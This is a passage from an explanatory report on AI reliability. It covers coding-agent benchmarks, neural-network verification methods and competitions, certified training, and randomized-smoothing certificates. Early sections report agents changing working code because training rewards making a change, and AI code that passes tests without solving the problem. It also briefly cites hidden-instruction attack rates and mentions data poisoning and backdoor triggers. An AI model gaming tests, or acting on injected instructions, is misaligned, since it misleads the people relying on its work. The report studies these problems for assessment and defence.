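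They then varied the instructions for two of the models and also measured how often each model fixed real bugs under the same instructions. Most figures have a margin of error of six or seven percentage points.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6: left fixed code alone | Sonnet 4.6: fixed real bugs | GPT-5.4 mini: left fixed code alone | GPT-5.4 mini: fixed real bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0% | 72.0% | 60.5% | 60.8% |
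| Edit the code to fix the bug | 56.5% | 70.0% | 36.5% | 69.0% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 65.5% | 71.5% | 47.5% | 67.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 80.5% | 72.5% | 88.5% | 65.5% |

For GPT-5.4 mini, the second and fourth instructions produce similar accuracy on real bugs, but the agent leaves 36.5% of working code unchanged under the second and 88.5% under the fourth. A company comparing the two set-ups by their benchmark scores would probably judge them equally good. The improvement came from telling the agent that making no change was acceptable, since telling it to reproduce the bug did not help by itself. More thinking time had no significant effect, which suggests that the problem was not simply haste. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute the unnecessary changes to training, which mostly rewards models for producing a change.

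The better instruction also made agents more likely to leave broken code alone. In another 150 tasks, a weaker agent had already tried to fix the bug and failed, so the code still needed work. GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone in 77.3% of these tasks when given only the bug report, and in 93.6% when given permission to do nothing. For Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. The instruction made both agents more passive without making them much better at telling working code from broken code. Pan and colleagues would count an agent as reliable when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person, but an agent that stops because it wrongly believes the job is done does not meet that description.

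Even the accuracy figures for coding agents may be too high, because a fix counts as correct if it passes automated tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four experienced open-source developers to review 296 contributions written by AI. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, they would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests, and in many cases the code did not solve the underlying problem. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) cautions that the models had only one attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and that better prompting might remove many of the faults.

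### Why a measurement is not yet a guarantee

In traditional engineering, reliability is a probability, and calculating it requires a definition of failure, a description of the demands the system will face, and limits on its operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these is settled for AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by unsafe means, its users may ask for almost anything, and the websites and software around it keep changing. In the meantime, they offer their metrics for comparing agents and do not present the scores as probabilities of failure in use.

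Even if an agent completed all 26 airline tasks in all five runs, an airline could not use those 130 successes to set an upper limit on the failure rate among its own customers. The tasks are not a random sample of those customers' requests, and five runs of one task provide little evidence about a different one. Even a random sample would leave out attackers, as it did for the refund assistant. Gray Swan's tracker does include them. Within 15 attacks, hidden instructions compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. But real attackers can make more than 15 attempts or use methods that Gray Swan did not.

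Small tests are also likely to miss rare failures, which matter when they are catastrophic. US aviation rules, for example, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Running the 165 GAIA questions five times gives 825 attempts per model. If an agent did something disastrous once in every 10,000 attempts on average, independently each time, a test of that size would have about a 92% chance of missing it.

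## What can be proved about a neural network?

Testing inputs one at a time cannot establish a worst-case guarantee for an image classifier, because there are too many to check. Images in MNIST, a standard benchmark of handwritten digits, have only 784 pixels each, but if every pixel could take just two values, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ versions of one digit, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. Verifiers therefore calculate with whole sets of inputs. Their methods differ mainly in how precisely they calculate the network's possible outputs, and the more precise ones need more computing.

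### Three bounds for one small network

Singh and colleagues explain their verifier, DeepPoly, with a network that has two inputs. The first half of it is small enough to verify by hand:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)
*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)
*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

ReLU, the non-linear step in many networks, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A unit such as *h*₁ is active when the input to its ReLU is positive, and inactive otherwise.

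Suppose both inputs can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the specification requires *y* to be at most 2.5. The simplest method works through the network, computing an interval that contains the possible values of each quantity. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ lies between −2 and 2, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2. So does *h*₂, and *y* is therefore at most 4. This bound doesn't settle whether *y* can exceed 2.5. In fact *y* can't reach 4, because *h*₁ is 2 only when *x*₂ is 1, and *h*₂ is 2 only when *x*₂ is −1. The method misses this because the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same *x*₂.

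A better method keeps a formula for each unit as well as a range. Between −2 and 2, the straight line *z*/2 + 1 never falls below ReLU(*z*). Replacing each ReLU with this line gives

*y* ≤ (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/2 + 1 + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1 = *x*₁ + 2.

Now *x*₂ cancels out and the bound falls to 3, which is still too high to prove the property.

The exact answer comes from considering which units are active.

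| Active units | *y* equals | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2*x*₁ | 2 |
| Only *h*₁ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 2 |
| Only *h*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In each case the network is a linear formula, and none of the four formulas can exceed 2, so the property holds. The proof took four calculations instead of one, and each additional unit can double the number of cases.

### From intervals to DeepPoly

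The first method, interval propagation, takes only about twice as much computation as running the network, since it tracks two numbers per unit instead of one. *AI2*, the SRI Lab's 2018 paper by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, made it one option in a more general scheme. For each kind of layer, they defined a rule that takes a shape containing every possible input to the layer and returns a shape containing every possible output. If every rule is sound, the final shape contains everything the network can produce. *AI2* could use intervals, zonotopes or polyhedra as its shapes, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021).

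A zonotope describes each quantity as a sum of shared terms, which preserves the information that *h*₁ and *h*₂ both depend on *x*₂. In *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018) designed special zonotope rules for ReLU and two smoother functions. On the small network, their ReLU rule places each unit between *z*/2 and *z*/2 + 1, so *y* lies between *x*₁ and *x*₁ + 2. The upper bound is again 3, but the lower bound is −1, which is worse than the interval bound of 0, so a more elaborate shape does not improve every bound. The 2021 review also notes that the advantage over plain intervals shrank on the largest networks in the *AI2* experiments.

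General polyhedra can be much more precise because they allow any number of linear constraints. Unfortunately the number of constraints can grow exponentially, which rules them out for networks with thousands of units. DeepPoly is a compromise that allows each unit exactly one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound, plus a smallest and largest value. If the input *z* to a ReLU ranges from *l* (below zero) to *u* (above zero), the upper bound is the line

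*u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*),

which becomes *z*/2 + 1 when *l* is −2 and *u* is 2. For the lower bound, DeepPoly picks either 0 or *z*, whichever leaves the smaller area between the two lines. Keeping both would be tighter, but the constraints could again multiply from layer to layer.

To bound a unit deep in the network, DeepPoly writes it as a formula in the units of the previous layer, then replaces each of those with its own linear bound, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes this procedure, called back-substitution, and ranks DeepPoly among the most widely used verifiers of its type. In the small network, *x*₂ cancelled because the formulas were written in terms of the inputs before any numbers were substituted. Every layer requires back-substitution through all the earlier ones,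 so the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the network's depth.

*Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020) explains that DeepPoly loses precision only at undecided units, those that may be active for some inputs in the set and inactive for others. If *x*₁ ranged only from 0.5 to 1 and *x*₂ from −0.5 to 0.5, both units would always be active and DeepPoly would find the exact maximum of 2 at once. Smaller sets of inputs usually leave fewer units undecided, which is a large part of why researchers can prove much more about tiny changes to one photograph than about photographs in general.

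### Exact answers and their cost

One way to get an exact answer is to turn the whole network into a mixed-integer program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each undecided unit gets a switch *a*, which is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. For the two units in the small network, the constraints are

*h* ≥ 0, *h* ≥ *z*, *h* ≤ 2*a*, *h* ≤ *z* + 2(1 − *a*).

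When *a* is 1, the second and fourth constraints force *h* to equal *z*. When *a* is 0, the first and third force it to be 0. A solver that maximises *y* under these constraints will therefore find a maximum of 2. If the solver could also set *a* to a fraction, adding the last two constraints would give 2*h* ≤ *z* + 2, or *h* ≤ *z*/2 + 1, which is the line that led to the bound of 3. Requiring the switches to be whole numbers therefore accounts for all the extra precision and all the extra work. *Boosting Robustness Certification of Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) combined such programs with faster approximate methods and got much more precise results than the verifiers of the time.

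Most leading verifiers now use branch and bound, which tries a cheap bound first and splits the problem only where that bound fails. On the small network, the cheap bound of 3 is too high, so the verifier splits on *h*₁:

- If *h*₁ is inactive, *y* is at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1, which never exceeds 2. This half needs no more work.
- If *h*₁ is active, *y* is at most (*x*₁ + *x*₂) + (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/2 + 1, which can still reach 3. The verifier splits again on *h*₂ and gets the exact formulas 2*x*₁ and *x*₁ + *x*₂, neither of which exceeds 2.

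The proof takes three cases instead of four. The difference is small here, but in a network with hundreds of undecided units, the proof may be feasible only if the verifier can discard nearly all the cases early.

A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the range of *x*₂ at zero lowers the linear bound from 3 to about 2.67 in each half, and further cuts lower it more. This works well with a few inputs but badly with thousands of pixels. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLU units on larger networks.

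The verifier α,β-CROWN improves the quickly computed bounds. Any line *αz* with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound for ReLU(*z*), so the program adjusts the slopes to get the best final bound. DeepPoly considers only the lines 0 and *z*. The β part incorporates the decisions made at each split into the bounds. All of this runs on graphics chips.

Such improvements are unlikely to make every case easy. Verification is NP-hard, as Sotoudeh (2020) notes in *Abstract Neural Networks*, and existing algorithms slow down exponentially as networks gain units. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes a set of test problems that shows why. Edoardo Manino designed the set by turning 3-SAT problems, a hard type of logic puzzle, into small ReLU networks. Each network can produce a certain output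 exactly when its puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method can do.

### ACAS Xu: from days to two minutes

The best-known test of these methods is a set of 45 networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the situation of the two aircraft, such as the distance between them. Its five outputs score the possible pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen.

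Researchers wrote ten properties for these networks. One requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and six to a single network each, which makes 186 checks. These properties are more ambitious than most properties of image classifiers, because each covers a range of encounters rather than slight variations on one.

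The first attempts took between seconds and days per check, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, the organisers allowed 116 seconds per check so that all 186 would fit into six hours. Three verifiers settled every check, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of them. Better bounds and splitting account for much of the progress, but so do graphics chips, and the published times don't separate the effect of the algorithms from that of the hardware.

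The verifiers proved 139 of the 186 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is an encounter in which the network gives unwanted advice, but that advice does not necessarily cause a collision. A proof does not rule out a collision either, because each check covers only a single piece of advice. To prove that a series of decisions keeps two aircraft apart, a verifier would also have to model how the aircraft move between decisions.

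A specification format introduced in 2026 can express relations between two runs of a network, or between two networks. A new set of 50 checks tests whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning roughly that a larger input always leads to a larger output, and four tools showed that the property fails in all 50.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers in VNN-COMP 2026. A year earlier, eight teams had entered and one withdrew (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track in 2026 had 3,373 checks on 467 networks. Each check had a time limit, and the verifiers ran on rented machines of equal cost.

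| Place | Verifier | Team | Proved | Refuted | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and partners | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | Stony Brook University | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | CEA-List and partners | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | George Mason University | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | RWTH Aachen University | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
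| 11 | nnenum | Stony Brook University | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |

The winner solved 94% of the checks, but almost a third of the checks come from one benchmark whose networks have only about 4,000 weights, and two verifiers solved every one of those. The official ranking limits that benchmark's influence by counting all benchmarks equally. It also deducts 15 times as many points for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, because verifiers have bugs.

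SuperSimple is a useful baseline because its author deliberately left out branch and bound. It first searches for an adversarial example (an input altered slightly to make the model get it wrong) and then tries CROWN-type bounds. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, so most of the proofs evidently needed more than bounds that take little computation. The gap is somewhat exaggerated because SuperSimple ran without a graphics chip and the designers of several benchmarks had removed the images that such bounds could already handle.

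Vibecheck, which came second, is largely the work of an AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. The program combines nearly all the techniques described above, and its developers think that one component, a fast branch-and-bound solver for graphics chips, may be new. It scored 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0. It also solved more than twice as many checks as nnenum, an older verifier from the same university that Wehbe and Bak also entered, but nnenum ran without a graphics chip, so not all of this difference comes from better code. The organisers found no wrong answers from Vibecheck and one from α,β-CROWN. Writing a strong verifier used to take a specialist team years. The result suggests that this effort is no longer the main obstacle to proving things about networks, though the problem itself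 is still difficult.

### Large networks, narrow properties

The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million weights. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 checks on it. Each check concerns one photograph. Some allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The comparison below shows how network size relates to the breadth of what verifiers have proved.

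| Networks | Weights | What one check covers | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state, within fixed limits, of a system with 2 to 6 variables | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | A range of encounters between two aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | One small picture, with tiny changes to every pixel | 123 of 200 |
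| Indoor object recognition | 466,000 to 7.4 million | One view of an object, with a tiny camera movement | 99 of 100 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | One photograph, with changes to between one and all of its pixels | 18 of 18 |

In the benchmark on indoor object recognition for robots, the limits are typically a movement of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A robot's camera will move further than that when somebody closes a door. At the other end of the table, a proof covers every state that a controller might meet, and an engineer could build a safety case on it, but those networks are thousands of times smaller than VGG-16.

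The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Some competition networks have 67 million weights, many of them zero, but only two inputs, and five verifiers solved every check on them. The vision transformers, image models built similarly to language models, have fewer than 80,000 weights, yet the competition's winning verifier failed on 77 of 200 checks. Their layers multiply values that all depend on the input, and these products are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. One verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. That result is hard to trust because the benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the false properties that might have exposed a wrong proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

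Nobody proved any property of the networks for recognising traffic signs. These networks restrict weights and signals to +1 and −1 so that they can run on cheap hardware. The winner found counterexamples in 36 of the 45 checks and did not resolve the other nine.

Verification is more promising for some mid-sized industrial problems. Collins Aerospace, a maker of aircraft systems, contributed networks with 60,000 to 262,000 weights that estimate how long a mechanical part will last. The properties to be checked either allow several sensor readings to vary by between 5% and 40%, or require the estimate to move in the right direction as the readings change. Seven verifiers solved all 62 checks. This broadly fits the assessment in *Developing programming language support for end-to-end verification of neural AI agents* (Daggitt, 2025) that verification algorithms now work for small to medium-sized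 networks. Daggitt adds that using them in practice has been harder than researchers expected, partly because they must be connected to other tools that analyse the rest of the system.

### Training networks so that proofs succeed

A verifier may fail to certify an ordinary network because the network is fragile, or because its internal structure makes the bounds loose. Certified training deals with both problems. The training program surrounds each picture with a small box of altered versions, propagates the box through the network, and calculates the largest error the bounds allow. It then adjusts the weights to reduce this worst-case error, not just the error on the original picture.

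Networks trained with plain intervals have often ended up with better guarantees than networks trained with tighter bounds. This is surprising because tighter bounds estimate the worst case more accurately. Singh and colleagues expected them to work better when they suggested using DeepPoly's rules in training in 2019.

Part of the explanation is that training needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights. Interval bounds change smoothly, but DeepPoly's lower bound can jump because the method switches between two lines. When *l* is −2 and *u* is exactly 2, the lower bound is 0. If a small change in the weights pushes *u* just above 2, the lower bound becomes *z*, and the smallest value allowed for the unit drops from 0 to −2. Training proceeds in small steps and works badly with such jumps. Back-substitution also makes the final bound depend on products of weights from many layers,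 so a small step can have large effects.

Another part is that interval training changes the network until intervals describe it well. Suppose the two units in the small network were ReLU(*x*₁ + *wx*₂) and ReLU(*x*₁ − *wx*₂), where training can set *w* anywhere between 0 and 1. The true maximum of *y* is 2 for every *w*, while the interval bound is 2 + 2*w* and the linear bound is 2 + *w*. Training to lower either bound will reduce *w*, but the interval bound falls twice as fast as *w* decreases. At *w* = 0 both bounds are exact and the property is trivial to prove. However, the network now ignores *x*₂, so it will do its job worse if *x*₂ carried useful information.

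Recent methods try to limit this loss of accuracy. MTL-IBP combines the error on adversarial examples found by an attack with an error computed from interval bounds, and the developer chooses how much weight each gets. After training, a precise verifier such as α,β-CROWN checks the network, so the certificate does not rely on the loose interval bounds.

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen used MTL-IBP to train six networks for the 2026 competition on two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and TinyImageNet, which has 200. Every colour value in a picture may change by up to a set amount, measured on a scale with 255 steps, so 2/255 means up to two steps in either direction. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which no permitted change can alter the answer.

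| Pictures and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
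| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Ladner and colleagues describe these networks as state of the art. Ordinary classifiers get well over 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures right. The network with a guarantee at 2/255, a change that people can barely see, is more than ten percentage points less accurate. At 8/255, the network gets more than 40% of pictures wrong even without an attack, and its guarantee covers just over a third of all pictures. Few companies would accept that in a product. Randomised smoothing can handle larger networks, but its guarantees are probabilistic.

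The unfinished checks make some of these comparisons uncertain. At 2/255, the wide network has a certified accuracy of 60.28% and the standard one 66.04%, but α,β-CROWN ran out of time on more than twice as many pictures for the wide network. If all the unfinished checks had ended in proofs, the wide network would have reached 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%. The standard network is easier to certify, but it is not known which of the two is more robust. Far fewer checks were unfinished for the networks trained for changes of 8/255, as one would expect if training for larger changes produces networks with a simpler structure.

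α,β-CROWN failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 checks within 1,000 seconds each, and those failures alone used almost 35 days of machine time. Kaulen argues that better training is of limited practical value if nobody can establish the resulting guarantees on a reasonable budget. He turned 60 of the checks, including some of the unfinished ones, into a competition benchmark, and the winner solved 38 of them. Certified accuracy describes a fixed set of test pictures, so a company that wanted the same guarantee for a customer's new photograph after release would have to run the verifier again on that photograph.

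## Does a robustness certificate make a model secure?

The verifiers described so far analyse a network layer by layer, which limits them to small networks or very small changes. Randomised smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It runs an image classifier on thousands of noisy copies of a picture, takes the most common answer, and uses the votes to calculate the certified radius, which is how far somebody could alter the picture without changing that answer. Others had already proposed the idea, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the largest radius that the votes alone can support.

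### From votes to a radius

The procedure for one picture has four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the picture and add random noise to every colour value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ (sigma). Run the classifier on the copies and note the most common answer.
2. Make 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that answer.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the answer's true vote share, meaning its share over all possible noise. No rival can have more than the remainder.
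4. If the lower bound is above one half, convert the bounds into a radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The second step uses new copies because an answer that won a small sample will tend to look slightly too popular in that sample. The formula for the radius is

*r* = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)),

where *p*₁ is the lower bound for the top answer and *p*₂ the upper bound for the runner-up. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For example, 99% of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326. If σ is 0.5 and the bounds are 0.99 and 0.01, then

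*r* = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16.

About 99,100 votes out of 100,000 are enough for these bounds.

The formula works because vote shares can only change gradually as the picture changes. For any network, moving the picture by a distance *d* changes Φ⁻¹ of each answer's share by at most *d*/σ. In the example, the top answer starts at 2.326 and the runner-up at −2.326, a gap of 4.652. When σ is 0.5, each can move by at most 2 per unit of distance, so the gap closes by at most 4 per unit, and the runner-up cannot catch up within a distance of 1.16. Cohen and colleagues also proved that some classifier with the same vote shares changes its answer just beyond the radius, so certifying a larger radius requires knowing something about the network besides its vote shares.

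The formula is exact, but nobody can calculate the true vote shares of a neural network, so the bounds come from a sample and may be wrong. In the 2019 experiments, each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of giving a false radius. A company that issued 10,000 certificates at that rate could expect up to ten to be false.

This guarantee is statistical, but unlike the refund assistant's 1% bound, it still holds when an attacker chooses the input. The randomness comes from the noise, which the defender draws after the picture arrives, so an attacker can choose the picture but not the noise. The guarantee applies only to the whole voting procedure. A company that certified its classifier this way and then ran the network once per picture to save money would have no guarantee.

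### What it costs

Certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds on a 2019 graphics card. Getting an answer without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the photograph, but the system abstained on 12% of pictures.

Using fewer copies also shrinks the radius. With σ at 0.5 and a unanimous vote, the largest radius anyone can certify at 99.9% confidence is 0.75 from 100 copies, 1.23 from 1,000 and 1.91 from 100,000. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* that certification still usually takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs per picture. They propose to estimate mathematically how noise spreads through the network and to sample from that estimate, which was up to 494 times faster on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. They argue that the guarantee still holds.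 But the confidence bound then applies to an approximation of the network derived for small noise, so it is only as good as that approximation.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy. The noise at σ = 0.5 is more than 150 times as large as the change certified in the example above, and a classifier trained on clean photographs performs poorly on images that noisy. Developers therefore train the network on noisy pictures. More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the picture.

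The main alternative for large classifiers is to build the network so that its output can never change by more than its input does. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the radius is then the gap between the network's two highest scores, divided by √2. Computing it takes one run of the network and has no sampling error. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained what is probably the largest such network so far, with two billion weights.

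| Method, tested on ImageNet | Radius | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Runs per certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing (2019) | 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 100,100 |
| Smoothing (2019) | 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 100,100 |
| Smoothing (2019) | 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 100,100 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% | 1 |
| LipNeXt (2026) | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% | 1 |

At a radius of 1, the 2026 network is well behind the smoothed classifier of 2019, even allowing for a margin of error of about four percentage points in the older figure, which comes from only 500 pictures. Its advantages are speed and certainty. A system that has to certify each picture as it arrives can find time for one run but rarely for 100,000.

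### How large is a radius of 1.16?

The radius is an ordinary straight-line distance. To calculate it, take the change in each colour value on a scale from 0 to 1, square the changes, add them up and take the square root. A typical ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 values in all. In the 255 steps that image files use, a radius of 1.16 allows an attacker to change

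- one value completely, from 0 to 255, or
- 100 values by about 30 steps each, or
- 1,000 values by about 9 steps each, or
- all 150,528 values by about three quarters of a step each.

Image files store values in whole steps, so an attacker who changes every value must change each by at least one step. Even this smallest change moves the picture by 1.52, which takes it outside the certified region, although nobody could see the difference. Yet the certificate covers some visible changes, such as a bright dot. It is also hard to compare with the certificates in the previous section, which limit the change to each value separately.

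### Stable answers and right answers

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people read too much into certificates. A certificate's radius is only a distance within which the model's answer does not change. Researchers usually describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which assumes that the picture is genuine and the answer correct. In a laboratory they know both, because they chose the pictures and have the labels, but an operator knows neither. If somebody has already altered the picture and fooled the model, the certificate covers the wrong answer, and the nearest change that alters this answer may well restore the right one.

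The simplest example is a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same answer 75% of the time. When σ is 0.5, the formula gives it a radius of about 0.34 on every picture. If that answer were "speed limit", every stop sign would be certified as a speed limit sign.

This classifier would have a certified accuracy of at most 0.1% on a test set with 1,000 equally common categories, because certified accuracy counts only correct answers. The example is therefore a serious objection to relying on a certificate for one new picture, but a much weaker objection to comparing models by their certified accuracy on labelled pictures.

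Experiments also support the worry about individual pictures. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) altered photographs by more than the certified radius while keeping them natural-looking. Smoothed classifiers mislabelled the altered pictures but still issued certificates for them. On a collection of small photographs, the average radius was larger for the altered pictures than for the originals, so a large radius is evidently not a sign that a picture is genuine. All of these certificates could be technically valid, since the wrong labels were stable.

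Cullen and colleagues conclude that certificates may amount to "security theater" if they lead companies to neglect other protections. They think a missing certificate is the only reliable signal an operator gets, but it is a poor sign of an attack. At a radius of 1, the 2019 smoothed classifier labeled 57% of ordinary pictures correctly but could certify only 37%, so roughly a third of its correct answers would have lacked a certificate even with no attacker present.

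### The case for certifying small changes

The best-known defence of this research predates the critique. In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue that a model must at least resist small changes if it is to be used where security matters. (ℓp names a family of ways to measure the size of a change, including straight-line distance.) Real attackers may do other things too, but a model whose answer depends on meaningless specks has evidently learned the wrong features. The group has a stake in the question because it develops certified networks. Two of its members later built LipNeXt.

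Distance can be defined precisely, but it is a poor measure of whether a change looks harmless to a person, which is what attackers care about. Mangal and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that nobody can define "looks the same" precisely enough to prove anything about it. A second model could judge similarity, but an attacker could then try to fool both models at once.

They also argue that certification ends a long cycle in which researchers publish a defence, others break it, and the first group patches it. Accuracy measured against known attacks is an upper limit that may fall if someone invents a better attack. Certified accuracy is a lower limit on the model's true accuracy under any attack, including future ones, provided that the attack stays within the radius, the ordinary pictures resemble the test set, and small changes never alter the right answer.

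A certificate does end the cycle of attack and defence for attacks within its radius, which is a real advance over a defence that has not been broken yet. It gives no guarantee against larger changes to the input. Ghiasi and colleagues used such changes, so their attack did not disprove any certificate.

### What an operator may conclude

Mangal and colleagues prove that if a picture passes a certified check, it is not an adversarial example. Cullen and colleagues say that adversarial examples can have certificates. Both are right, because the first result holds only if the attacker cannot have moved the picture further than the radius checked. If that radius is 1.16, for example, the original must be within 1.16 of the received picture, so both get the same answer. Without a limit on the attacker, the original could be outside the radius and get a different answer.

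For the example with a radius of 1.16, the permissible conclusions are as follows.

| What the operator knows | What follows, at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| The received picture has a certificate | The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every picture within 1.16 of it |
| Also, nobody can have changed the picture by more than that | The original would have received the same answer |
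| Also, the classifier is right about the original | The answer is right |

The certificate provides evidence for only the first row. The second row needs evidence about the attacker, and the third needs evidence about the model's accuracy. Cullen and colleagues accept the reasoning in the second row, so the disagreement is mostly about how often an operator can justify the assumption in that row and whether buyers will notice it.

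The certificate also does not guarantee that the system will keep answering. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the radius can make the vote so close that the system abstains. Abstaining may be harmless for a camera that opens a door, but it can be as dangerous as a wrong answer for one that has to recognise a pedestrian.

### Attacks outside the radius

Slightly rotating or shifting a photograph takes it outside the certified region, because almost every colour value changes. Suppose that neighbouring values in a picture typically differ by 10 steps out of 255. Moving the picture sideways by one pixel, which most people would not notice, then changes it by a distance of about 15, or 13 times the radius in the example.

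Patches are another gap. Mangal and colleagues mention stickers that make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign to a vehicle, and glasses that fool face recognition. These objects change a small area of the picture a lot. If every colour value in a square of 20 × 20 pixels moves by half its range, the new picture is at a distance of about 17 from the original. Unlike a shift, a patch is easy to see, but a passer-by may mistake it for graffiti.

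A robustness certificate does not cover poisoned training data, because the attack happens before there is a model to certify. Someone who can tamper with the data may teach the network to give a wrong answer whenever a particular mark appears. Smoothing the finished network would certify that wrong answer like any other, as long as the network still gives it when noise is added. The certificate does not cover prompt injection either, because text has no useful equivalent of a small change in brightness.

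Researchers have built separate certificates for several of these attacks. For rotations, a certificate can limit the angle instead of the change in colour values, so that it covers every rotation up to a stated number of degrees. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies the voting idea to training sets in which an attacker has changed some of the labels. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists further versions for shifted pictures, poisoned data and hidden triggers. These extensions suggest that work on small changes was a useful foundation. However, each certificate has its own limit and drawbacks, and two certificates do not automatically cover a combined attack, such as a rotated picture with a sticker on it.

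Certificates can help an attacker by showing where an attack cannot succeed, which narrows the search. For this reason, *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recommends keeping them confidential.

How much protection a certificate adds depends on what attackers can do most easily. An online shop might use a classifier to decide whether a customer's photograph shows a damaged product. The customer controls every colour value in the uploaded file, which is the situation small-change certificates are designed for, and smoothing would stop some invisible tampering from working. But a dishonest customer could also photograph somebody else's broken kettle. The classifier would correctly identify a broken kettle and its certificate would be valid, yet the shop would still pay for a kettle that was never damaged.

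## Why have these proofs not carried over to large language models?

The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million weights, and each proof about it covered slight changes to one photograph. Large language models are harder to verify partly because they have billions of weights. But even a verifier that could handle any network would need a specification, and nobody can write one that is both precise and correct for most of what people want from a chatbot.

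### Why bounds loosen in a transformer

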